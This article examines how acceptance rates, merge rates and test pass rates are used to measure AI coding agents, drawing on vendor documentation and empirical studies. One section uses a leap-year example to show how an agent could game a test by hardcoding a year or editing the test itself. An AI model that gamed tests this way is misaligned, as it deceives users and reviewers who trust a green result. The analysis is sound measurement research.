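# Acceptance rates, merged pull requests and passing tests as measures of AI coding agents

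## What do acceptance rates, merge rates and pass rates count?

AI coding tools use a language model to write and change software. There are two broad kinds. A coding assistant works inside a programmer's editor and proposes code, often a line or two at a time, for the programmer to accept or reject. A coding agent takes on a whole task, reading the program's files, editing them and running commands over many steps until it has a finished change to return. Many products now contain both. GitHub Copilot and the editor Cursor began as assistants and have since added agents, while Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are mainly agents.

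Companies that sell or buy AI coding agents rely on three rates to judge them. The acceptance rate is accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown. The merge rate is merged pull requests (changes submitted to a project for review) divided by pull requests opened. The pass rate is the share of tasks or tests that the code passes. Each rate counts a different event, and the events happen at different times.

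### From suggestion to merge

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how edits are suggested by Cursor's Tab assistant, whose model handles over 400 million requests a day. Each time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model predicts the next edit. If its confidence is high enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it. The acceptance rate is the number of accepted predictions divided by the number displayed, so it excludes predictions that fall below the confidence threshold.

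An agent does much more before a person sees anything. According to OpenAI, each task in the cloud version of Codex runs in its own container, an isolated computing environment that holds the user's code. The agent reads and edits files there and runs commands, including the project's tests, before the user inspects the result.

A test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the answer the test's author expects. The test passes if the two match. The agent runs tests as it works, the programmer may run them again, and many projects also use continuous integration (CI), a service that runs the tests automatically whenever somebody submits a change. A pass rate can come from any of these runs, and it can count either tests or tasks. An agent that passes nine out of ten tests on each of ten tasks has a pass rate of 90% if one counts tests, but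 0% if one counts tasks and a task needs all its tests to pass.

The change then goes to the project as a pull request. Reviewers read it, comment and may ask for revisions, and someone with authority over the project either merges it into the shared code or closes it. The merge rate is the number of pull requests merged divided by the number submitted, according to the formula in GitHub's *Glossary* (2024). The glossary's definitions column swaps the entries for merge rate and successful builds, but the formula is correct.

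Acceptance, merge and pass rates don't change if the merged code breaks a month later. GitHub does list the change failure rate, which is the percentage of deployments that caused a failure in live use. However, it leaves each customer to calculate that rate from its own systems.

### What the vendors show their customers

The four vendors' current documentation differs more than their shared vocabulary suggests. The table lists the relevant figures from GitHub's and Anthropic's metrics references, Cursor's *Usage Analytics* and OpenAI's *Governance*, a guide for companies that manage Codex.

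| Vendor | Acceptance | Pull requests | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (Copilot) | Inline suggestions accepted ÷ inline suggestions shown | Counts of pull requests created and merged, with those of Copilot's cloud agent listed separately | None |
| Cursor | Counts of Tab suggestions shown and accepted; amount of agent-edited code suggested and accepted | Counts of pull requests that cloud agents opened and that were merged | None |
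| Anthropic (Claude Code) | Edits that users accepted ÷ edits that Claude Code proposed | Merged pull requests with at least one Claude Code line ÷ all merged pull requests | None |
| OpenAI (Codex) | None | None for Codex's own pull requests; counts of the reviews Codex performs | None |

Vendors define acceptance differently. Besides the acceptance rate for inline suggestions, GitHub reports a broader count of acceptances that includes the chat panel. Clicking "apply to file" or the Copy button adds one to that count, but selecting the same text by hand and pressing Ctrl+C does not. A programmer who uses the Copy button to study a block elsewhere is therefore counted as having accepted it. The 2024 glossary's formula for the inline rate counts a partly accepted suggestion the same as a fully accepted one.

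When Copilot's agent mode writes changes directly into a user's files, GitHub records the lines added and deleted but excludes the edits from its suggestion-based metrics, including acceptance rate. As a team moves its work from inline suggestions to agents, its acceptance rate therefore describes less and less of its code.

Anthropic applies the acceptance rate to an agent, Claude Code. Swarmia, which sells engineering analytics, explains in its documentation, *Claude Code activity breakdown*, that the rate is the number of accepted actions divided by the total number accepted or rejected, where an action is a proposal to edit or create a file. Swarmia also warns that an engineer could accept 200 lines from Claude Code while producing a pull request of 10 lines, because the agent's later attempts may replace most of what it wrote earlier. Anthropic likewise states that its total of accepted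 lines does not track later deletions. JetBrains, which makes programming editors, counts a line from its chat-based agents as accepted unless the user discards it or rolls it back, so the user doesn't have to approve it.

OpenAI's compliance export does not provide the acceptance rate, which OpenAI says is "almost 100% since users usually accept the change first". Users have to accept an agent's change into their files to try it out, so they accept it before they judge it. The export also omits lines of code, which OpenAI calls a "noisy proxy for productivity" that can encourage the wrong behaviour, and measures of code quality. OpenAI has not avoided such counts entirely since then. Datadog's *OpenAI Codex*, the manual for a monitoring service that collects Codex data, now includes lines added and removed that are attributable to Codex, and OpenAI's *Reviewing Work and Codex usage and using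 Personal Analytics in ChatGPT Desktop* mentions "accepted code" among the things individual users can look up about their own work.

GitHub records the opening and merging of a pull request on the days they happen, so dividing one day's merges by the same day's openings mixes different pull requests. If an agent opens ten on Friday and four on Monday, and the team merges eight of Friday's batch on Monday, Monday's "merge rate" is 200%. A sound rate follows one batch until its outcomes are settled. Amplifying, a tracker of public agent activity, does roughly this for Codex's cloud service. Of 2,142,760 pull requests over eight settled weeks from 31 August to 25 October 2026, projects merged 1,839,235, or 85.8%. The total is an estimate from public signals, and it misses most of the work that Codex does on programmers' own machines, which appears under the programmers' names.

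Anthropic's percentage is the share of merged pull requests that contain at least one line from Claude Code. It is not a merge rate, because it leaves out pull requests that reviewers rejected. It measures how widely a team uses Claude Code in the work it merges. Anthropic is strict about which lines qualify: it matches the merged code against Claude Code sessions from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after, and drops any code that a developer has rewritten by more than 20%. Anthropic says the result underestimates Claude Code's impact. That may be right for lines, but the rule for pull requests is generous, since a thousand-line change with one line from Claude Code counts in full.

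GitHub now counts pull requests that Copilot reviews as well as those it writes. *Copilot-reviewed pull request merge metrics now in the usage metrics API* (2026) announced the new counts in April as a way for customers to compare merge rates with their own baseline. The merge figure can now include code that one AI system wrote and another reviewed.

No vendor's dashboard shows a pass rate. The closest measure in GitHub's material is the CI success rate, which its 2024 glossary defines as successful runs divided by attempted runs, and customers have to calculate it themselves. Pass rates are used in the benchmark scores published with new models and in training those models.

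### Buyers, product versions and training

The rates help buyers judge whether a tool is worth its price. In its guide for companies trying out Copilot, GitHub names the acceptance rate among the "leading indicators", early signs close to the coding itself, that companies can use to make a case for or against buying it. GitHub is fairly cautious in the guide. It bases the threshold for moving on on a survey, in which more than 40% of active trial participants should say they would be "very disappointed" to lose Copilot, and it warns against reading causes into downstream measures. GitHub goes further in its current documentation, where it tells customers that a high acceptance rate for inline suggestions "indicates that suggestions are relevant and useful". Research on this reading goes back to a 2022 GitHub study that linked acceptance to how productive developers felt. In *Claude Code usage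 analytics*, Anthropic also presents the acceptance rate as a sign of whether teams find the suggestions valuable. If the rate is lower than expected, Anthropic advises companies to consider training staff to write better prompts, but doesn't mention that staff may have been right to reject the suggestions.

Vendors use merged pull requests to make the financial case for coding agents. Anthropic recommends its contribution metrics as a way to "demonstrate ROI" (return on investment). GitHub publishes an "adoption multiplier", which divides the average number of pull requests merged by engaged Copilot users by the average for passive users. In GitHub's example, 20 a month against 10 gives a multiplier of 2. Engaged users are those who used a qualifying feature on at least two days out of 28. People who write code all day easily meet that threshold and would merge more pull requests than occasional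 contributors with or without Copilot, so the multiplier cannot separate the tool's effect from the habits of the people who adopt it. OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* is more explicit about this limit in its user surveys, which it says do not causally measure return on investment.

Companies can use these rates to decide which version of a product to ship, usually through an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the two groups' rates. They also quote such figures when announcing new models. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more "accepted and retained" characters for a new Copilot model. The second figure also reflects whether users keep the code they accept, as does the persistence rate, the share of accepted code still in place after a stated time.

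Cursor reported that its new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher accept rate. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would show 79 and users would accept 32% of them, or about 25 again. Nearly all of the improvement in the rate comes from showing fewer suggestions. Programmers may well benefit, since they get the same help with fewer interruptions. But this is different from writing better code, and a higher acceptance rate could come from either.

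The counts can also shape the model through reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each of the model's attempts a numerical reward and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Acceptance is easy to turn into a reward. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment in which a modified open-source coding editor logs a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes other edits or lets ten seconds go by. Cursor trains its Tab model on the same sort of response from its users, on a far larger scale.

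Some coding agents are trained to pass tests and to write code that suits reviewers' preferences. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), the company trained GPT-5-Codex, a coding model released in September 2025, with reinforcement learning on real-world coding tasks. It wanted the model to write code that mirrors human style and pull-request preferences, follow instructions closely, and run tests repeatedly until they pass.

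In each of these roles, the rate is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they care about. A buyer who wants working software, for example, looks at merges. A proxy becomes less reliable when people or a training process optimize for it directly. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, some will hang up on customers. AI researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a stated goal while defeating its purpose. When the goal is a training reward or a test score, they usually call it reward hacking. Neither term implies an intention to deceive.

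### Four ways to turn one test green

A program with one function and one test is enough to show the problem. The function should return the number of days in February for a given year.

```python
def days_in_february(year):
    return 28

def test_leap_year():
    assert days_in_february(2024) == 29
```

A function that should return the number of days in February returns 28 for every year. Its test checks that the result for 2024, a leap year, is 29, so it fails. A user asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The user needs the right answer for every year. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years ending in 00 must be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 2100 will not be.

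Four patches (sets of changes to existing code) make the test pass. One implements the full leap-year rule. Another makes every fourth year a leap year, without the exceptions for century years. A third only adds a line like "if the year is 2024, return 29". The fourth leaves the function unchanged and changes the 29 in the test to 28.

| Patch | Test | 2024 (should be 29) | 2028 (should be 29) | 2100 (should be 28) | Kind of fix |
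|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full leap-year rule | Passes | 29 | 29 | 28 | Genuine |
| Every fourth year | Passes | 29 | 29 | **29** | Incomplete |
| Return 29 if the year is 2024 | Passes | 29 | **28** | 28 | Gamed |
| Edit the test to expect 28 | Passes | **28** | **28** | 28 | Gamed |

Bold marks a wrong answer. A genuine fix meets the user's requirement. An incomplete fix is an honest attempt that passes the check but fails part of the requirement, and a gamed fix passes the check by bypassing the requirement. The patch that treats every fourth year as a leap year is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, so most programs that used it would never show the fault. The patch that singles out 2024 goes wrong in February 2028. Editing the test leaves the program wrong about 2024, the year the failing test covered.

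In the column for 2100, both gamed patches are right because the untouched code returns 28 for that year, while the honest but incomplete patch is wrong. A second test that checked only 2100 would fail the honest patch and pass the two gamed ones. Counting wrong answers does not reliably separate honest patches from gamed ones, because the difference is in how they arrive at their answers.

All four patches pass the one test, so each has a pass rate of 100%. Rerunning the test in CI doesn't change this, because CI runs the test that is in the project, and in the fourth case that test has been edited. A training process that gave a reward of 1 for a passing test would give it to all four.

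Suppose the user trusts that green result and accepts whichever patch the agent proposes. The acceptance rate for the task is then one out of one. The user submits the patch as a pull request, a colleague sees the green mark and merges it, and the merge rate is also one out of one. Whichever patch it was, it would appear on Anthropic's dashboard as one more merged pull request with Claude Code's help. Even a patch that edits the test would qualify, because Anthropic's list of excluded files covers test data such as snapshots and recordings but not ordinary tests.

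In a program this short, a user who reads the patch before accepting it will probably notice a bare "2024" in the code, or a change that is only a new number in a test. Either is easy to miss in a patch of several hundred lines across thirty files. The every-fourth-year patch is hard to catch at any length, because many people believe that is the rule, and a reviewer who believes it will approve the line even after reading it carefully.

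## Does a higher acceptance rate mean better suggestions?

GitHub bases its case for the acceptance rate on a study of its own users, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022). The study compared how productive people felt when using Copilot with logs of their usage. The researchers emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 replies to four weeks of usage data. Respondents rated twelve statements from 1 to 5, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the average served as a productivity score.

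Users accepted 27% of the suggestions that Copilot displayed. A user's acceptance rate had a correlation of 0.24 with the productivity score, so differences in acceptance account for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the differences in how productive people felt. This relationship is weak, but it was the strongest that the researchers found for any single measure.

Ziegler and colleagues had expected the persistence rate to be a better measure of productivity, because a developer who accepts a wrong suggestion and then deletes it loses time on both steps. On average, 64% of a user's accepted suggestions were unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes, or 76% after ten minutes if lightly edited suggestions are included. But the persistence rate hardly correlated with the productivity score, at 0.06 for 30 seconds and 0.00 for ten minutes. They suggest that a rough template can help a developer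 more than a correct but obvious line, even if the developer keeps little of the template.

That may well be true, but the study did not measure whether the code worked. The closest it came was asking respondents whether they agreed that their code was better with Copilot than it would have been without it. Their answers are opinions, and the acceptance rate also depends on the opinions of the same developers, who judge each suggestion in a moment. A developer who mistakenly thinks that every fourth year is a leap year will accept a patch that uses that rule, keep it and feel productive.

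Ziegler and colleagues wrote that perceived productivity is not necessarily actual productivity, and they declined to recommend acceptance as the sole criterion of quality. They noted that a developer who accidentally accepts 80% of suggestions because of a faulty Tab key will probably not be more productive.

### Feeling faster and working faster

Researchers have to time people at work to find out whether acceptance rates track productivity. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with 243 participants, most of them computer science students. Each had 35 minutes to solve short programming tasks, either without AI or with one of several language models, through inline suggestions or a chat window. A task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests.

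The models are now outdated, but the comparison is still useful. CodeLlama-34b is a larger version of CodeLlama-7b, and GPT-3.5 scored highest of the three on standard coding benchmarks. Without AI, participants took an average of 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Time per task, against no AI | Inline suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 4.2 |
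| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 5.1 |

CodeLlama-34b ranks last by acceptance rate but close behind GPT-3.5 by time saved. Acceptance rates matched participants' ratings of the tool, as they had at GitHub, but not how quickly participants finished. In their comments on the inline suggestions, 54% of the people who used CodeLlama-34b complained that it lacked context, compared with 32% of those who used the smaller model.

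The gap between 5% and 9% is not statistically significant, and neither is the 64 seconds that CodeLlama-34b saved compared with working without AI. The times combine the inline and chat versions of each model, while the acceptance rates come only from the inline versions. With only three models, one reversal in the ranking could also be due to chance.

Persistence tracked productivity better here than in GitHub's study. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 stayed more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, in line with the task completion times. GitHub had found that persistence was unrelated to how productive people felt, but that counts against persistence only if people judge their own productivity well.

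METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in large projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

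The developers could estimate task times reasonably well, with forecasts that correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. If everybody overestimates how much AI helps by the same amount, a comparison between developers, such as GitHub's, can still be sound, so METR's result does not refute the 2022 correlation. But it shows that people can use a tool for months and still be wrong about whether it saves them time.

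The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Those ten took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026.

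Murali, Maddila and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale*, which describes CodeCompose, Meta's internal assistant. CodeCompose had by then made 4.5 million suggestions to 16,000 developers. They consider the acceptance rate a good measure of product usage, but say that a high rate does not necessarily mean that developers are more productive, which a company has to measure separately.

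### Who is accepting

The acceptance rate also depends on the user. In GitHub's 2022 data for the United States, users accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours, although the underlying model was the same. The researchers' analysis suggested that this difference came from habit rather than from people being more relaxed at weekends. Users accepted more suggestions during the hours when they usually coded.

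*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions that 113 developers at a large technology company had accepted or rejected. The past acceptance rates of the developer and the project both distinguished accepted suggestions from rejected ones, but the suggestion's length and its similarity to the code above it did not. The paper's prediction model uses these two rates, a few timing and context averages, and the version of the editor, with no information about the suggestion itself. It was right 92% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, where guessing would score 50%.

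Quality may still affect acceptance. Length and similarity are crude measures, and Jiang and colleagues say that the most important factor, whether the code matches what the developer intends, can't be observed when the suggestion appears. A high past rate may also mean that the tool suits a project. The rate did seem to respond to one real change in quality. Acceptance was lower in newer versions of the editor, and the company attributed this to its model, which was trained on older code and had fallen behind as software libraries changed.

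Still, a manager who compares one team's 35% acceptance rate with another team's 20% may mostly be comparing the teams' habits. An A/B test avoids this problem by randomly assigning users, which spreads eager and reluctant ones evenly over the two versions. Random assignment doesn't help if the new version makes its suggestions longer or shorter, or shows fewer of them.

### What counts as one suggestion

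Zoominfo, which sells business data, tracked Copilot use among its 400 developers by acceptance rate because GitHub recommended that measure based on the 2022 study. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 26 days in late 2024, the developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of the suggested lines. An accepted suggestion therefore contributed only about 60% as many lines as the average suggestion shown. Either developers preferred the shorter suggestions or they took only parts of the longer ones. The 33% counts a partly accepted suggestion as accepted, as GitHub's formula does, and Bakal and colleagues note that a suggestion of one line counts the same as one of hundreds.

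A vendor can therefore raise the acceptance rate by splitting suggestions into shorter ones, as Ziegler and colleagues warned. Suppose an editor shows ten two-line suggestions and the user accepts three, a rate of 30%. If the editor instead offers the same code one line at a time, and shows the second line only after the user accepts the first, the three acceptances become six. There are still seven rejections, because the second line of a rejected suggestion never appears. The rate rises to six out of thirteen, or 46%, although the user ends up with the same code.

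A tool that picks suggestions by how likely programmers are to accept them can end up favouring short ones. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, trained a model on Copilot logs to predict which suggestions programmers would accept. They then took correct solutions to 164 small Python problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and used the model to score the pieces. When the programmer had already written at least the first line, the highest-scoring piece lay within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it was a single token, which is a word or part of one. An assistant that picked its suggestions this way would often offer one word when it had the whole correct answer. The researchers caution that they trained the model only on Copilot's own suggestions, which may have been short to begin with.

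GitHub optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later said that this could favour many simple, short suggestions. It now also optimises for the number of accepted characters that stay in the code.

Meta offers one line at a time for a different reason. Its developers found it jarring when a large block of suggested code pushed their own code down the screen. A developer who wants five lines presses Tab five times, and each press counts as an acceptance. Murali and colleagues reported an acceptance rate of 22% for CodeCompose, counting only suggestions that stayed on the screen for at least 750 milliseconds, so that the developer had a chance to read them. The rule is sensible, but it raises the rate by shrinking the denominator. If an editor displays 100 suggestions, 40 of them vanish within 750 milliseconds because the programmer keeps typing, and the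 programmer accepts 13 of the rest, the rate is 22% under Meta's rule and 13% without it. Meta also found that 8% of the code its developers typed came from accepted suggestions.

### Showing fewer suggestions

Cursor trains its Tab model to decide when to stay out of the way. Jackson and colleagues explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model displays nothing. Let p be the chance that the user will accept. The average reward for displaying the suggestion is then

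0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = 0.75p − 0.25 + 0.25p = p − 0.25.

The average reward is greater than 0, the reward for displaying nothing, exactly when p is greater than 0.25. If the chance of acceptance is 40%, a suggestion earns 0.15 on average and the model should display it. At 10% it earns −0.15, so the model should display nothing. For a different threshold t, the reward would be 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. The 25% is a minimum for each suggestion, so a model that followed the rule perfectly would have an overall acceptance rate above 25%.

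The model learns from the rewards that its suggestions earn with real users, and never calculates p from a formula. Cursor releases a new version, collects users' responses and begins the next round of training. This process takes an hour and a half to two hours.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both models handled the same traffic, users accepted about 1% more suggestions than before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.011). Because the published percentages are rounded, the increase could be from 0% to 2%.

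GitHub publishes enough data to do the same calculation for Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature that predicts the user's next change to existing code. GitHub tested each 2025 release against the version then in use. The last column below is the product of the other two changes, assuming GitHub's percentages are relative changes.

| Release | Suggestions displayed | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
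|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, new model | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

April was the only one of Copilot's three releases in which users accepted substantially more suggestions, even though it was the weakest by acceptance rate. The November release had the largest rise in acceptance rate, but users accepted fewer suggestions than before.

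Fewer suggestions can still be an improvement. Cursor argues that unwanted suggestions distract programmers and break their flow, and that even a perfect model should sometimes suggest nothing, because nobody could guess what the user will do next. Participants in Mozannar and colleagues' RealHumanEval study complained that frequent suggestions disrupted their thinking, and they were three to ten times as likely to accept a suggestion when they had asked for it. GitHub's users had complained about too many suggestions before the May release, and in the November test the rate at which users dismissed suggestions fell by 25.6%.

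Mozannar and colleagues' 2023 paper uses time to work out when a suggestion is worth the interruption. In a simplified version, reading a suggestion takes V seconds, writing the code by hand takes W, fixing an accepted suggestion takes E, and the programmer accepts with probability p. With the suggestion, the programmer spends V + pE + (1 − p)W on average, instead of W. The suggestion saves time when p is greater than V ÷ (W − E). If it takes 2 seconds to read the suggestion, 10 to write the code by hand and 2 to fix an accepted suggestion, the threshold is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%, the same as in Cursor's example.

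The threshold is much lower for a long suggestion that saves a lot of work. Suppose a block of code takes 30 seconds to read, ten minutes to write by hand and two minutes to fix. Accepting it saves eight minutes, so the threshold is 30 ÷ 480 seconds, or about 6%, and the block is worth displaying even if users reject nine out of ten like it. An editor with a flat 25% threshold would hide the block, so its acceptance rate would go up but its users would lose time. Cursor says its real reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion, which may correct for this, but it has not published the formula.

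These calculations also assume that E covers every fault in the accepted code. If nobody notices a fault at the time, E is zero and the suggestion looks better than it is.

A separate filter can raise the acceptance rate, as training can, without changing the model that writes the code. JetBrains users accept about 30% of the completions they see, according to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), which studies models that decide when to request and display completions. A filter that hid every completion the user was going to reject would raise this to 100%, but the accepted code would be the same.

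*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that uses signals such as typing speed, pauses and recent file changes, but no code, to block requests when the developer seems unlikely to accept a suggestion. The acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, while requests to the language model fell by about 35%. Removing suggestions that developers would have rejected can't explain the whole rise. Before the filter, developers accepted 18.4 of every 100 suggestions. If the filter had removed 35 of those 100, all of them rejections, the rate would have risen only to 18.4 out of 65, or 28%. The rest of the rise may have come from developers being more receptive because the tool interrupted them less, or from different work in the later months. The study compared the periods before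 and after the change and had only nine active developers, so it cannot separate these explanations.

Real filters also hide some suggestions that people would have accepted. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect of hiding the 52.9% of Copilot suggestions that looked least promising, 8.7% of which programmers had accepted. They estimated that the acceptance rate would rise from 22.5% to 45.6%, but expected this to be an overestimate. It is, because their formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances. Out of 100 suggestions, the filter hides about 53, including 4.6 that programmers accepted. That leaves 17.9 acceptances out of 47.1 suggestions, or 38%. The rate rises by more than two thirds, but programmers lose a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted. Whether they would benefit overall depends on how much reading time the filter saves them, and the researchers said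 that finding out would take a study with real users.

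## What does a merged pull request show about its code?

A merge seems to mean more than the acceptance of an inline suggestion, which takes a user seconds. By the time a project merges a change, the change is finished, the project's tests have usually run, and someone responsible for the code has had a chance to read it. Most research on how often projects merge agents' work uses one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by 1 August 2025. Researchers mostly study a subset of 33,596, from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users).

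*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports that projects had merged 71.5% of these 33,596 pull requests, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. The merge rate ranged from 43.0% for GitHub Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI Codex. Among requests that reached a decision, the median time was under an hour for Codex and 13 hours for Copilot. Codex opened 65% of the requests, so the overall rate mostly reflects its results. Going by the counts in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), projects merged 51% of the requests from the other four agents.

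These are the products as they were in mid-2025. Amplifying's estimate for Codex in autumn 2026 is 85.8%, which is close to the older figure, though it covers a much wider set of projects.

### Why the ranking changes

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers pull requests collected from 489 Python projects up to November 2025. It excludes requests that were still open and estimates each agent's merge rate with a statistical model that allows for some projects merging more than others.

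| Agent | AIDev subset, all requests | Python projects, settled requests | Python projects, adjusted for project |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 75.8% | **84.3%** |
| Devin | 53.8% | 37.8% | 43.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 69.4% | 59.6% |

Claude Code ranks third in the first column and first in the last. In pairwise comparisons, projects were significantly more likely to merge its pull requests than those of Copilot, Cursor or Devin. Its lead over Codex could be due to chance, since the sample has only about 200 Claude Code requests.

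Adjusting for project can reverse a ranking of agents by merge rate when the agents send their work to different projects. Suppose agent A sends 90 pull requests to a lenient project, which merges 85, and 10 to a strict one, which merges 5. Its merge rate is 90%. Agent B sends 10 to the lenient project, which merges all of them, and 90 to the strict one, which merges 60. Its merge rate is 70%, although it has a higher rate than A in both projects.

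The same thing happens when researchers compare agents with people. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers changes to the files that set up servers and networks. It reports merge rates of 78.9% for human requests, 76.3% for requests that disclose an agent's involvement, and 87.4% for agent requests that don't. But within the same project, and allowing for size and date, undisclosed agent requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than human ones, and disclosed ones were 10 points less likely.

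*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), by Watanabe, Li and colleagues, also found a much higher merge rate for Claude Code. Projects merged 83.8% of the 567 pull requests it examined from early 2025, against 59.0% in AIDev. Some of this gap comes from the exclusion of open requests, which made up 54 of the 797 the search had found. Counting them as unmerged would lower the rate to roughly 78%. To compare each agent request with a human one by the same author in the same project, the researchers also dropped 176 that had no match. The remaining requests came from people who had already contributed to the project. Projects merged 91.0% of those people's own requests, so the agent's work did somewhat worse even with the author held constant.

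The type of task affects the merge rate but explains little of the ranking of agents. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements, so an agent that mostly writes documentation will tend to have a higher merge rate. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) gives the rates for each agent and task. Codex is far ahead of Copilot in every category, including documentation (92% against 61%) and bug fixes (82% against 42%). If Copilot had the same mix of tasks as Codex and kept its own rate for each, projects would have merged about 43% of its requests, the same as they did. The categories are broad, though, and one agent's bug fixes may be harder than another's.

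A more likely cause is the stage at which each agent's pull requests are opened. According to *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), a developer starts each Codex task and reviews the result before opening the pull request. Devin and Copilot's agent open requests from their own accounts. If Codex produces something useless, the developer can discard it without opening a request, so the failure never counts toward Codex's acceptance rate. A failed attempt by Copilot is more likely to stay on record as a closed or forgotten request. This would also help explain how Codex's requests get a decision within an hour, since the person deciding may have already read the code.

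The account that opens a pull request can affect whether it is merged, even when the code is the same. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes, describes a case in crewAI, an open-source project for building AI agents. An agent opened a pull request that deleted two lines, and it stalled because nobody approved it. Four weeks later, a developer opened one that deleted the same two lines. Another contributor approved it after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

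Developers with the right permissions can also merge their own work without approval. In the same study, 61% of the human requests that nobody else had approved were merged, compared with 12% of such agent requests. The author did the merging in 88% of those human cases. When somebody else had approved a request, 95% of agent requests and 96% of human ones were merged. Airbyte, a project that moves data between systems, merged 152 of 162 human requests but only 71 of 169 from agents. In 136 of those 152 human requests, the author merged the work without approval, so Airbyte's human merge rate is weak evidence of what reviewers thought of the code.

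### What reviewers read and why they say no

A pull request closed without merging is weak evidence of bad code. Ehsani and colleagues read 600 unmerged requests. In 228 cases (38%), no person had engaged meaningfully with the request. Another 142 duplicated existing work, and 99 failed the project's automated checks. Reviewers called the code incorrect or incomplete in only 34 cases (6%). Watanabe and colleagues could find no explanation for 64.1% of the 92 rejections in their sample. In other samples, the agent was at fault more often. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a hand reading of 717 requests, in which 35.7% of rejections occurred because the agent failed to do the task correctly.

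When reviewers do comment, they mostly discuss the code itself. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises Haider and Zimmermann's analysis of 19,450 comments on specific lines of agents' changes. The most common theme was whether the code worked correctly, followed by its structure, documentation and style. Reviewers also draw on their knowledge of the rest of the project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests named something that already existed elsewhere in the project. In one, the reviewer of a documentation change pointed out that a different function, defined in a file the agent had not changed, was the more common choice.

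However, the 19,450 comments came from only 3,177 requests, about 9% of the AIDev subset. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran found no review comments on 90.6% of requests overall, and none on 98.2% of those from Codex. Someone may still have read the code in a request without comments. The developer may have reviewed it before opening the request, for example, but no one else can check what that review covered.

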